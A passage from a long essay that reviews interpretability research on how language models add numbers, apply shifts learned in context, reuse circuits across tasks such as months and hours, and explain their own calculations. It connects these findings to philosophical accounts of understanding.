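Beckmann and Queloz call this procedure content-agnostic, because it completes "Harry Potter" and "Marie Curie" in the same way. But they deny that it embodies a principle, since it does not connect any facts, and nothing about Harry Potter follows from anything about Marie Curie.

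In its strict form, the circuit can also only repeat a token that is already in the prompt, so it could not output 7 if no earlier sum had come to 7. Some induction heads are less strict and match words by meaning, for instance across languages.

### Picking up a shift

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave six language models up to 32 examples of "off-by-one addition", in which every answer is one too high. The models then had to solve a new sum whose right answer did not appear among the earlier answers. All six picked up the rule to some extent and did better with more examples, and Llama-3 (8B) and Phi-4 were nearly perfect after eight. All six are small models from 2023 and 2024, so their failures are weak evidence about the largest models of 2026.

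Ye and colleagues then looked inside Gemma-2 (9B), which has 42 layers of 16 attention heads each. They ran it on two prompts that differed only in the example answers: 1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3= and 1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=. They took a head's output from the first run, inserted it into the second, and let it influence only one chosen part of the network. If the answer moved from 7 back towards 6, that head had helped to add the extra 1. This method, called path patching, picked out 18 of the 672 heads, in three groups:

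- Eight "previous token" heads work at the example answers. By the "=" in 1+1=, the model has already prepared to output 2, but the next token is 3. These heads look back from the 3 to the "=" and record the mismatch.
- Six "function induction" heads work at the final "=". They look at the earlier answers, collect the recorded mismatch, and add "+1" to the residual stream.
- Four "consolidation" heads in the last two layers seem to combine this with other information to settle the output.

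The arrangement resembles the induction circuit, since one group of heads stores information that another retrieves. Here, though, the second group retrieves the difference between the expected answer and the actual one rather than a token.

To test this description, Ye and colleagues disabled the six function induction heads by replacing their outputs with those from the ordinary prompt. With 16 examples, the intact model got 86% of off-by-one sums right. With these heads disabled, it got none right and gave the ordinary sum every time. Disabling six randomly chosen heads had little effect. The model went back to ordinary addition rather than producing random wrong numbers, so the six heads must contribute the shift, while other parts of the model do the adding.

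Another experiment used prompts without addition, such as "2=2, 3=", which the model would normally complete with 3. Adding the heads' outputs from off-by-one prompts raised the score of 4. Each head contributed only part of the rule. For a number *x*, one head raised the score of *x* + 1, another raised the scores of all digits greater than *x*, and two weaker heads lowered the scores of *x* and *x* − 1. Together, the outputs of nine such heads amounted to "add 1".

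The 18 heads are not the whole mechanism. Ye and colleagues measured how far the model preferred the ordinary answer, 6, to the shifted answer, 7. The difference in scores was 7.17 on the ordinary prompt and −1.26 on the off-by-one prompt. When they disabled all heads outside the circuit, it was 0.56 on the off-by-one prompt. The circuit therefore reproduced

(7.17 − 0.56) ÷ (7.17 + 1.26) = 78.4%

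of the change. But 0.56 is still positive, so on average the circuit alone slightly preferred 6. Adding six more heads raised the figure to 89%, which is just enough to tip the average preference to 7. Two of the six did not fit any of the three groups.

### The same heads in other tasks

Ye and colleagues found similar groups of heads in Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, although Mistral's consolidation heads had a weaker effect. They also tested whether Gemma-2's six function induction heads work in other tasks. Models reuse circuits for ordinary addition too, but here they reuse the shift.

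The first task was addition with answers that were two too high. The second was a multiple-choice exam in which every answer moved one letter along, so that B replaced A. The third was a Caesar cipher that replaced each letter with the one two places later in the alphabet. The fourth was addition in base 8. In all four, disabling the six heads made the model much worse at the altered task and better at the ordinary one.

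The exam is the most striking case, because answering a question requires the model to recall facts about a school subject, which is unrelated to adding single digits. Yet the heads that turn 6 into 7 also help to turn A into B. This is reuse in a strong sense, because intervening on the same components changes the output in tasks with different subject matter. The model kept some of its ability to shift exam answers and letters after the intervention, so other heads must contribute to those tasks.

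The heads also respond to the size of the shift. One that mainly adds or subtracts 2 has a stronger effect when the examples use a shift of 2 than when they use a shift of 1, so the model does not just switch on a fixed "+1".

A person who had grasped "add the same number every time" would find a shift of 7 hardly more difficult than a shift of 2, but Gemma-2 and Llama-3 generally did worse as the shift grew. Gemma-2 did better than this trend would predict at 10 and −10, perhaps because it reads numbers one digit at a time and such a shift usually leaves the last digit unchanged. It also did better with even shifts than with odd ones. This unevenness suggests that the model has several partial procedures for shifting rather than one general rule. Ye and colleagues studied only artificial two-step tasks in which the second step is a shift, and they do not claim that the mechanism can learn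 arbitrary functions.

### A shift or a principle

Addition in base 8 can distinguish someone who understands carrying at eight from someone who adds 2 to the base-10 answer. Base 8 uses the digits 0 to 7, and its second column counts eights instead of tens. The sum 5+6, which is 11 in base 10, is therefore 13 in base 8 (one eight and three ones), and adding 2 gives the right answer. But 2+3 is 5 in both bases because 5 is too small to carry, so adding 2 wrongly gives 7.

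In base-8 addition, a column carries when it reaches eight. Each carry adds 2 in its own column compared with base 10, so the correction to the base-10 answer can be 0, 2, 20 or 22. For example, 45+46 is 91 in base 10 and 113 in base 8, a difference of 22, because both columns carry. Ye and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that models may treat base-8 addition as "adding 22 to the sum". Adding 22 gives the right answer here, but a wrong one whenever either column does not carry.

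In one experiment, Gemma-2 received prompts with 32 examples of two-digit addition in base 8, and the test sums were sorted by what happens in the units column.

| Sum of the units digits | Example | Base-10 answer | Base-8 answer | Correct, out of 100 | Base-10 answer given, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 8 | 60+16 | 76 | 76 | 93 | 93 |
| 8 or 9 | 13+35 | 48 | 50 | 16 | 68 |
| 10 or more | 25+16 | 41 | 43 | 14 | 83 |

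The model mostly added in base 10, following neither rule. Always adding 2 would have given no correct answers in the first row and 100 in each of the others, while real base-8 addition would have given 100 in every row. The model's occasional corrections depended on the six heads, since it made none when Ye and colleagues disabled them.

When the units digits added up to 8 or 9, the model changed at least one digit in 32 cases out of 100, compared with 7 when they added up to less than 8. It may therefore have learned a little about when a sum needs correcting. But in half of those 32 cases it changed only the first digit. Together with the 68 sums it left unchanged, that makes 84 answers out of 100 that end in 8 or 9, digits that do not exist in base 8 and did not appear in the prompt's 32 examples. A pupil who understood even part of the system could have seen that those answers were impossible.

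Ye and colleagues suggest that the model can infer a simple shift but not the condition for applying it. The way the heads work may partly explain this, though nobody has tested that directly. The heads collect mismatches from the earlier answers, and in base 8 some examples have a mismatch of 2 and others have none. Pooling them would produce a weak tendency to add 2, which is roughly what the table shows.

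The result also shows how much the choice of test sums matters. The model would score 93% in base 8 on a test with no carries, but a system that can only add in base 10 could score 100% on the same test.

### Calling up a task the model already knows

Earlier work on in-context learning had found a small set of attention heads that carry information about which task the examples demonstrate. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied simple tasks such as giving the opposite of a word, the capital of a country or the French translation of an English word.

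To find the heads, they gave models prompts with the example answers shuffled, so that no rule connected questions and answers. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on prompts that did show the task, and measured how much more likely the correct answer became. From the 448 attention heads in the model GPT-J, they selected the ten with the largest effect across many tasks. The sum of these heads' average outputs for one task is a list of numbers they call a function vector.

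Adding the function vector to the model's internal state can replace the examples. Todd and colleagues tested this on words for which the model had given the right answer after ten examples. Without examples, GPT-J got an average of 5.5% of them right over six tasks, which rose to 57.5% when the vector was added. For the larger Llama 2 (70B), accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J almost never completed "When I think of *x*, I usually" with the opposite of *x*, but with the vector it did so 61% of the time.

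The vector has little effect when researchers add it in the last layers, which suggests that later parts of the model still have to carry out the task, such as turning "hot" into "cold". Those parts learned about opposites, capitals and French in training. The examples therefore identify a task that the model can already perform.

Off-by-one addition requires more than this, because the model has to apply one operation to the result of another. Ye and colleagues found that in Llama 2 (7B), the function vector heads are all in roughly the first half of the network and the function induction heads are in the last three layers. They suggest that function induction is a special case of the same general mechanism and occurs when a task has a late second step. Even so, only the combination is new, since addition and counting on by one are both familiar from training.

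### Symbols without fixed meanings

One way to stop a model from relying on familiar tasks is to give it symbols with no prior meaning. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained a small four-layer transformer on tables of operations written in letters. Some tables described addition on dials with 3 to 10 marks. Others described turning and flipping a triangle, a square or a pentagon, where the order of two moves can affect the result. All of the tables described groups.

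Each training text contained 200 facts such as *dc* = *c*, meaning that *d* combined with *c* gives *c*. The researchers assigned the letters at random for every text, so *d* might stand for 0 in one text and for a quarter turn in the next. The network that learned addition modulo 113 could give each number a fixed position on a circle, but this network could not do the same for letters because their meanings changed from text to text.

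The model became nearly perfect even on questions whose answer it could not copy from an earlier fact. Todd and colleagues described five ways to answer a question of the form *xy* = ? and built prompts to test each separately.

| Method | Facts in the prompt | Conclusion | Accuracy with 50 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the same fact | *xy* = *z* | *xy* = *z* | 100% |
| Copy the reversed fact | *yx* = *z* | *xy* = *z*, if order makes no difference | 98% |
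| Spot the symbol that changes nothing | *wy* = *w* | *xy* = *x* | 99% |
| Eliminate the other answers | *xx* = *y* and *xz* = *x*, in a group of three | *xy* = *z* | 97% |
| Regroup | *xg* = *f*, *gd* = *y*, *fd* = *z* | *xy* = *z* | 60% |

Elimination works as in a sudoku, because each symbol appears exactly once in every row and column of a group's table. Regrouping uses the associative law, *x*(*gd*) = (*xg*)*d*.

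Interventions showed how the network uses the first four methods. A single head does nearly all the copying. When Todd and colleagues transferred its output into a prompt that contained nothing to copy, the probability of the transferred answer rose by 0.91 on average, and no other head had an effect above 0.08. When a question includes a letter that changes nothing, one head raises the scores of both letters in the question and another lowers the score of that letter, so the network answers with the other one. For elimination, the network separately tracks which letters belong to the group and which ones earlier facts have ruled out. Swapping the information about group membership between two prompts produced the predicted answer 99.8% of the time.

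The network also did almost perfectly on eight-element groups that were not in its training. This is a better test than a new sum from a familiar table, because both the structure and the meanings of the symbols were new. The fact that *y* changes nothing is also closer to a principle than a shift is, because it is a general fact about the table that the network can use to answer questions about any other letter.

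But the network is worst at regrouping, which depends on the only law in the table's last row that holds in every group. Reversing a fact is valid only in some groups, yet the copying head raises the score of a reversed fact's answer even when that answer is wrong. The final answer may be wrong less often, because other parts of the network may correct the error. But the head itself applies a regularity whether or not the condition it depends on holds. Gemma-2 had the same kind of difficulty with carrying in base 8.

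The five methods do not explain all of the network's correct answers. When the network could not copy a fact in either direction, the methods could solve 84.7% of questions on average across prompts of different lengths, and the network solved 87.3%. The methods probably leave more than this 2.6-point difference unexplained, because the 84.7% figure is based on perfect regrouping, which the network has not mastered.

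### Crystallised and fluid understanding

Beckmann and Queloz borrow a distinction from the psychology of intelligence to describe what such experiments test. Crystallised understanding is a grasp of principles that a model acquired in training and can apply afterwards. Their example is the circuit for addition on the dial, which no longer changes once training ends. Fluid understanding is the ability to discover a new principle while working on a new kind of problem. They think a model could lack fluid understanding and still have the crystallised kind, so critics who describe language models as collections of stored procedures have not shown that the models understand nothing.

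The experiments with prompts complicate the distinction between crystallised and fluid understanding. Gemma-2's function induction heads acquired their role in training and stay fixed, but the shift they carry comes from the prompt. Similarly, the algebra network learned in training how to work out a group, then did so for groups that were new to it. In both cases a crystallised mechanism produces a success that looks fluid. This doesn't rule out calling the success fluid, since people also rely on what they have learned when they solve unfamiliar problems. But it suggests that fluid understanding comes in degrees, depending on how wide a range of new rules a system can discover. Gemma-2's range included small shifts but not shifts that depend on a condition.

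Beckmann and Queloz cite language models' difficulties with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) as evidence that the models have little fluid understanding. ARC is a series of puzzles designed by the AI researcher François Chollet. In the original version, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be that blue squares fall until they hit a red one. Most people find these puzzles intuitive.

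That evidence is now out of date. The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out how each game works and what the goal is by experimenting. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. This harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. A second harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra's best score with the second harness was 99.9%, and in its most thorough setting it needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels.

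The number of moves matters because a system could solve a game by trying everything. A player who needs few moves has presumably worked out the rules. Astra's notes also suggest that it worked them out, since they record objects, rules and plans in a compact notation that the model devised for each game. ARC Prize does not conclude that Astra has general intelligence, and points out that the games are closed worlds in which the same move always has the same effect. But a model that scores this well can clearly discover a much wider range of rules than a shift.

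The scores also depend heavily on the set-up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense long conversations. The weights were the same, so the low score showed only what the model could do when it lost most of its reasoning between moves, not that it lacked the ability to discover the rules.

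These scores don't identify the circuits that produced them. ARC Prize reports results, move counts and notes, but no interventions on the model's internal states. Astra might combine many narrow mechanisms like the function induction heads, or it might have a more general way of forming and testing hypotheses. Its notes are not enough to tell which, because a model may write down a correct rule and choose its moves on some other basis. A first test, which would not require access to the weights, would be to change one rule in the notes and check whether the next moves follow the changed rule.

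## One addition circuit used for sums, months and hours

The earlier example of using addition on a dial in a new setting was finding when a seven-hour shift ends if it starts at 22:00. A language model that answers 05:00 may have added 22 and 7, or it may have reproduced an answer from its training text. To tell which, researchers can look for the addition inside the model and check whether the same components also add plain numbers.

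In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model with 32 layers, plain sums up to 100 + 100 and questions about months ("What month is six months after August?"), weekdays and hours, which all repeat in cycles.

### Six months after August

Researchers had good reason to expect the model to handle these questions the way the small network handles addition modulo 113, because earlier work had found that language models represent months and weekdays as points on a circle. August is two thirds of the way round a circle of twelve months, and adding six months is another half turn, which leads to February. A model could therefore find the answer by rotation without computing the number 14.

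Llama does form the number 14. It adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, then converts 14 into February.

Feucht and colleagues first looked for where the model combines the two inputs. They searched the residual stream at the last token for small parts that carry the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer, and tested each part by swapping it between prompts. For example, moving the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December. Just before the MLP in layer 18, such swaps gave the predicted month in 93% of tests. Just after that MLP, they mostly failed, but swapping the answer worked. The same change happened at the same layer for weekdays, hours and plain sums.

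Feucht and colleagues next moved results between tasks. They ran the model on 6+8=, took the part of its state that carries the answer, and inserted it into an unrelated question about months. If the model uses ordinary addition for months, it should now answer February. Transfers from sums to months produced the predicted month about as often as the model answers ordinary month questions correctly. Transfers to weekdays and hours succeeded at least 40% of the time.

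In the reverse transfer, when the state came from "six months after August" and went into an unrelated sum, the model tended to output 14. Transfers from months to sums produced the predicted number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and they never made the model more likely to name a month. (The extra 100 may appear because questions about months never require a hundreds digit.) The model also distinguished 9 from 21, which both stand for September and are the same point on a circle of twelve, so it cannot be using that circle at this stage. The circle does appear at the position of the word "August" and again at the last token from about layer 22, after the model has done the addition.

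In layer 18's MLP, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, perform most of the computation. Like the units in the small network, they follow waves, but these waves repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. These periods suit decimal numbers. For example, the sum 14 leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2 and 4 when divided by 5, and together these remainders show that it ends in 4. The waves with longer periods help to distinguish 14 from 4, 24 and 34.

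Feucht and colleagues disabled these 28 neurons and, in a separate experiment, all the other neurons in the same MLP. The table gives the model's accuracy when the number added is at most one full cycle.

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 neurons left in that MLP | The 28 neurons disabled | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
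| Plain sums | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons matter in all four tasks, and the rest of that MLP matters much less. But the model stays well above chance without those 28 neurons, so it must have other ways of reaching an answer. The experiment in the second column leaves the other 31 layers intact, so it does not show that the 28 neurons can add by themselves.

The waves also affect the model's answers outside plain arithmetic. Feucht and colleagues trained probes to read the waves from plain sums, then used those probes to change the model's state during questions about months. Setting the waves to 6 in "four months after March" should change the answer from July to June. On average, these changes moved the answer towards the target, but only when the researchers amplified the waves tenfold. For some prompts, such as "three months after January", the changes largely failed. Later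 layers therefore seem to use more than these waves.

The weekday results are harder to interpret. In transfers between weekdays and sums, the model behaved as if Monday were day 5, but setting the waves directly worked best with Saturday as day 0. Feucht and colleagues say they do not understand how Llama numbers the days, although disabling the neurons shows that the model uses those neurons for weekdays.

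### What the model adds and what it fails to convert

Llama is much better at adding than at wrapping around at the end of a cycle. It answered every question about months correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% when the sum was larger. Accuracy was 68% for sums that pass December once and 31% for those that pass it twice. A person who subtracts 12 until the result is 12 or less would need only one more subtraction for 26 than for 14.

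The model often gets the sum right and then names the wrong month. For "twenty months after October", it should add 20 to 10 to get 30, then convert 30 to June. When Feucht and colleagues transferred the states from wrongly answered month questions into plain sums, the correct total appeared 63% of the time. An ordinary test would have counted these answers simply as failures, although the model had correctly applied addition to months and gone wrong afterwards.

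Llama is also poor at explicit modular arithmetic. It does worse on questions such as "What is (6 + 8) mod 12?" than on the equivalent questions about months. So the principle that carries over between tasks is ordinary addition, not modular addition. The model may have learned separately that 13 goes with January, 14 with February and so on, which would explain why it does worse on larger and presumably rarer totals. Feucht and colleagues did not study how this conversion works. They also tested only forward questions, so their results do not cover "four months before July" or the number of months between July and September.

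### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a different case of reuse in Claude 3.5 Haiku and described it in the company's online series, the Transformer Circuits Thread. To explain how the model adds 36 and 59, they broke its activity down into features, which are patterns that respond to recognisable things, and traced which features activate which others.

Claude adds two numbers along two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer, where features for adding numbers near 36 and 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit, where a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate of 92 is close enough to select 95 rather than 85 or 105. When asked how it got the answer, Claude instead describes carrying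 the 1, and this mismatch matters for the question of explanation.

The feature for 6 and 9 works like one entry in the addition table that children memorise. Lindsey and colleagues looked through ordinary text for other places where it was active, and found that many of them had no plus sign:

- In a table of astronomical observations, one period started at minute 6. Earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted that this one would end at minute 45.
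- In a business table, costs rose by nearly 9 thousand dollars a row. The last one was $26,880 and the next was $35,820, so the digits before the comma went from 26 to 35.
- In a list of references, the model had to give the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995.

The reference list provides the best evidence, because Lindsey and colleagues also intervened there. They replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, which should make the last digit 8, and the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. So the feature helps determine the year. The evidence for the other two tables is weaker, because it shows only that the feature is active and that its activity makes sense.

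The model can also use a sum without stating it. Given (4 + 5) * 3, it correctly answered 27. The features for 4 + 5 pushed it towards saying 9, but other features indicated that a multiplication followed, and the model used the 9 as an intermediate result. Lindsey and colleagues do not know how the model recognises that a citation or a table calls for addition. A person who understands addition has to be able to recognise this too, since neither contains any mention of it.

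### An algorithm or a bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models, mainly Llama3-8B, a close relative of the model Feucht and colleagues used. They concluded that these models have no coherent algorithm for arithmetic and rely on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules. This sounds like the opposite of Feucht and colleagues' conclusion.

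Nikankin and colleagues' main example is 226 − 68 = 158. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other properties, such as a number being even. Each rule makes 158 slightly more likely, and together they usually make it the top answer. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough to account for most of the model's arithmetic, and the researchers matched 91% of these neurons to a rule of this kind.

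Researchers tested the rules by disabling them. When they removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems to which it applied fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. Removing neurons for several rules that applied to the same problem lowered accuracy much more than removing an equal number of neurons for rules that did not apply.

Nikankin and colleagues also asked why the model gets some problems wrong. More rules applied to these problems than to those it got right, but the rules gave the correct answer slightly less total support. Some rules were inactive when they should have been active, such as a neuron for even numbers that did not activate for 226.

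Much of the apparent conflict with Feucht and colleagues comes from describing similar mechanisms at different levels. One of the 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five and the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by five. On its own, this is a heuristic, but the other neurons with the same period cover the other cases, and their combined output indicates the remainder of the sum when divided by five. Two more of the 28 track whether the sum is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues disabled just those two, the model gave more weight to answers that were off by one.

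Claude's two paths also fit this picture. A wave with a period of 10 represents the last digit, and slow waves can give a rough size. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* describes a similar split in other language models, with slow waves for the size of the answer and fast ones for properties such as whether it is even. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such waves exist but regard them as only part of the mechanism. They may be right, because a rule that responds only to results from 150 to 180 is not a wave with a period of 100, which would respond equally to results from 250 to 280.

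Whether the whole collection counts as an algorithm is still disputed. The simplicity and imprecision of each neuron do not settle this, since the units in the small addition networks are imprecise too, yet nobody denies that those networks have an algorithm. The large models' mistakes on problems that a general procedure would get right are a better reason for doubt, but not a conclusive one, because a pupil who knows column addition also makes mistakes. The pattern of mistakes is more useful than their number. Mistakes mainly where the waves blur would suggest a general procedure carried out imprecisely, while mistakes across whole regions of the addition table that no rule covered would suggest a patchwork. Nikankin and colleagues looked for gaps in coverage and did not find them, which fits an imprecise general procedure at least as well as a patchwork.

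Both groups agree that the model does not use the method children learn at school. This is unsurprising because Llama receives a number such as 226 as a single token, not as separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues note that models that process one digit at a time may add differently.

### Parts shared by other tasks

Circuit reuse also occurs outside arithmetic. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two language tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In the first, the model is given a text in which Matthew and Robert had fun at school and Robert gave a ring to someone, and it has to continue with "Matthew". In the second, it is given a description of a table holding a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and it has to give the colour of the pencil.

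By their count, the two circuits shared 25 of their 32 most important attention heads. In both tasks, some heads detect that a word has appeared before, and others copy one word from the context into the answer. The circuits differ in how the model selects the word to copy. In the name task, "inhibition" heads steer the model away from the repeated name, Robert, while different heads in the colour task direct it towards the object in the question.

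GPT-2 Medium always preferred the right name but chose the right colour only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were also active in the colour task, but they spread their effect over all three colours instead of suppressing the two wrong ones, which did slightly more harm than good. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make the circuit behave as it does in the name task, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The model therefore had components that could have helped, but the researchers had to direct them at the right words, so the 93.7% is evidence of what the components can do and not of an ability the model had.

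Some language models show a similar limit when arithmetic problems are written in words. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 open models problems such as 44 + 22 in digits and then in English, Spanish and Italian words. The median model got 87% right in digits, but only 36% in English words, 18% in Spanish and 7% in Italian. Anyone who can read the words "forty-four plus twenty-two" and add the digits can solve the problem in either format. The models had at most 32 billion parameters and had to answer immediately, so these results are weak evidence about the largest models of 2026.

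For each format, de Varda and colleagues identified a circuit, the 1% of units with the largest estimated effect on the answer. Of all the units in the digit circuit or the English circuit, about 15% were in both, compared with 8% for Spanish and 7% for Italian. Models with more overlap between digits and English did better in English. When a model hardly used its digit circuit for an individual problem in words, it also almost always got the answer wrong. Using the circuit made a correct answer more likely but did not guarantee it.

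This makes sense if the model often needs the digit circuit but also has to extract the right numbers and express the result. De Varda and colleagues are cautious about that interpretation because they measured which units matter, not what they compute.

Overlap between some tasks is interesting because tasks do not all use much the same components. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) found largely separate circuits for arithmetic and language tasks in five models. Other cases of sharing continue to appear, such as the one in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026). *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) sensibly concludes that researchers should not assume whether components are reused in a new setting.

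### What reuse proves

A model could pass a test on adding times without being able to add, by memorizing common sums. Reuse of the addition circuit shows that Llama doesn't rely only on memorized sums. When researchers replace the result Llama computes for a question about months with the result of a plain sum, Llama names the month that matches the new result. It treats months, hours and numbers as the same kind of problem, which is close to meeting Hills's requirement about similar cases.

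One objection is that two tasks may share neurons only because training favours solutions that save capacity. But sharing an adder saves capacity only if both tasks require addition. The saving explains why the model came to treat the tasks alike, and does not show that it treats them differently. People also learn general methods partly because they cannot remember every case. If an account of understanding concerns what a system can do now, the reason the system learned a method should not count against it.

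The objection is stronger when the shared part does something many tasks require, such as copying a word or choosing between yes and no. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* compares two tasks with yes-or-no answers and acknowledges that the components they share may process the answer rather than weigh the evidence. If so, sharing them would not show that the model had recognised a common principle.

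Two tasks can also share a component without sharing a procedure. The inhibition heads in GPT-2 Medium, for example, are active in both tasks but help in only one. Evidence of overlap alone, as in the work by de Varda and colleagues, cannot rule this out. The evidence for Llama is stronger because Feucht and colleagues exchanged results between tasks. If the same neurons had been doing something different in questions about months, a state taken from 6 + 8 would have been very unlikely to produce February. There is comparable causal evidence for the heads in Gemma-2 that shift both sums and exam answers, since disabling them damaged both tasks.

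The most serious problem is that all of these settings may have occurred in training. Ordinary text contains many questions about dates and times, and Lindsey and colleagues say that citations like the one from *Polymer* are relatively common in the public datasets they examined. Training could have taught the model when to use its adder separately for each kind of text. The model could then add in many settings without being able to recognise a new one that calls for addition, whereas a person who understands addition does not need training on each kind of table. It would still have the ability in the settings it had learned, but its success there would be poor evidence about any others.

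Llama's results with different wordings give some reason to worry. Feucht and colleagues rephrased their questions after they had found the 28 neurons, so these wordings were new to the search, though the model may have seen them before. Llama answered 86% of questions about 24-hour time in the military correctly, but only 39% of those about the time of a flight. When asked for the month in which a pregnant woman will give birth, it was right 19% of the time, compared with 81% for the original wording. Some of these failures may not be failures to add, because a model can also continue such prompts with something other than a month or a time. Disabling the 28 neurons lowered accuracy in all three cases, so the model does use them there, but not reliably enough to give the right answer.

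On Queloz and Beckmann's proposal, these wordings raise doubts about whether Llama reliably uses its circuit when it should. When Llama computes 30 for "twenty months after October" and then names the wrong month, it uses the circuit, but the circuit does not control the output.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, used small models to avoid uncertainty about the training data. They trained one to add six-digit numbers, worked out its algorithm, and copied its weights into a larger model. They then trained the larger model on 80% subtraction and 20% addition, and found that it used the inserted addition circuit for both. This shows that a model can reuse a known circuit for a new task. But the model needed training on subtraction to do this, so it did not apply an old principle in a new setting unaided.

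### An experiment that would decide

The missing experiment would test a model in a setting that researchers know was absent from its training. They could train a language model on text that includes plenty of arithmetic and the names of the months in order, but no passages that count forwards or backwards through a calendar or a clock, and then ask it for the month six months after August. To avoid training a new model, they could use an existing one with searchable training data and a prompt that describes an invented calendar, such as a year of nine months with made-up names.

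High accuracy alone would not show that the model was adding, because it might count along the list of months one at a time. The researchers would therefore disable the circuit the model uses for plain sums and repeat the questions. Accuracy should fall, but not on questions that need the calendar without addition, such as which month comes third. The researchers would then restore the circuit's activity using a recording from a plain sum with the same total. If the model then gave the right month, it would be using its procedure for adding numbers in a setting where no training example had required it.

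Each way of failing would show something different. If the model answered correctly with the circuit disabled, it would have the ability through a different mechanism. If it answered wrongly while the circuit held the right total, as Llama sometimes does, it would have recognised the problem as addition but failed to convert the result. If the circuit stayed inactive, the model would not have recognised the problem as addition, and it would seem more likely that training has to establish the reuse found in Llama and Claude separately for each setting.

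## Whether a model can explain what it has learned to do

The small addition network cannot explain its sums because it can output only 113 symbols, but a language model can at least try. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95 from 36 + 59, it described the method children learn at school of adding the ones, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. Its circuit instead combines a rough estimate of the sum with a separately computed last digit. Queloz and Beckmann cite this as a case in which a model can both do a calculation and explain it, but without the connection between the two that we expect in people.

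Whether Claude's explanation is a good one depends on the question it answers.

| Question | A correct answer | Claude's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why is the sum 95? | Three tens, five tens and 15 make 95. | Sound |
| How can someone work it out? | Add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. | Sound |
| How did Claude work it out? | It estimated the size of the sum and found the last digit separately. | False |

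Carrying contains the reason why 36 + 59 is 95, even though it looks like a mere recipe. The number 36 is three tens and six ones, and 59 is five tens and nine ones. The ones make 15, which is five ones and another ten. The carried 1 is that extra ten, so the total is nine tens and five ones.

Hills's list includes the ability to explain why *p*, and here *p* is the fact that 36 + 59 is 95, not the fact that Claude answered 95. So on her account, the explanation counts in Claude's favour even though it misdescribes what Claude did. People are often in the same position. Someone who knows by heart that 7 × 8 is 56 can explain it with seven rows of eight dots, although she pictured no dots when she answered.

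One correct explanation of carrying is weak evidence that a model understands it, because textbooks describe carrying so often that the model could be repeating them. A pupil can recite "carry the 1" without knowing that the 1 stands for a ten. Questions about mistakes would give better evidence. If the correct sum is 95, someone who understands carrying can say that a pupil who answered 85 forgot the extra ten, and that a pupil who answered 815 wrote down the whole 15 after the 8.

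If Claude's answer is a set of instructions, an ability-based test should also check whether Claude can follow them. A model that writes "six and nine make fifteen, carry the one" before giving the total has those words in its input when it adds the tens. The written steps can then guide the answer, so a description that is false when Claude calculates silently could be roughly true when it writes out the steps.

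Claude's answer is wrong as a description of its own workings. An ability account can treat this as a failure to understand those workings rather than a failure to understand arithmetic. But a true report of them would be a worse explanation of why the sum is 95, because it would give no reason for the rough estimate. Teaching a model to describe itself accurately does not necessarily improve its explanations of arithmetic.

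If an explanation showed understanding only when it gave the reasons that produced the answer, Claude would fail the test, and so would a person who knows 7 × 8 by heart. Understanding may still require some looser connection between doing and explaining.

### Stating a rule learned from examples

Claude's training text presumably included many explanations of carrying. A harder test is to ask a model to explain a rule it has learned only from examples. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave this test to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old.

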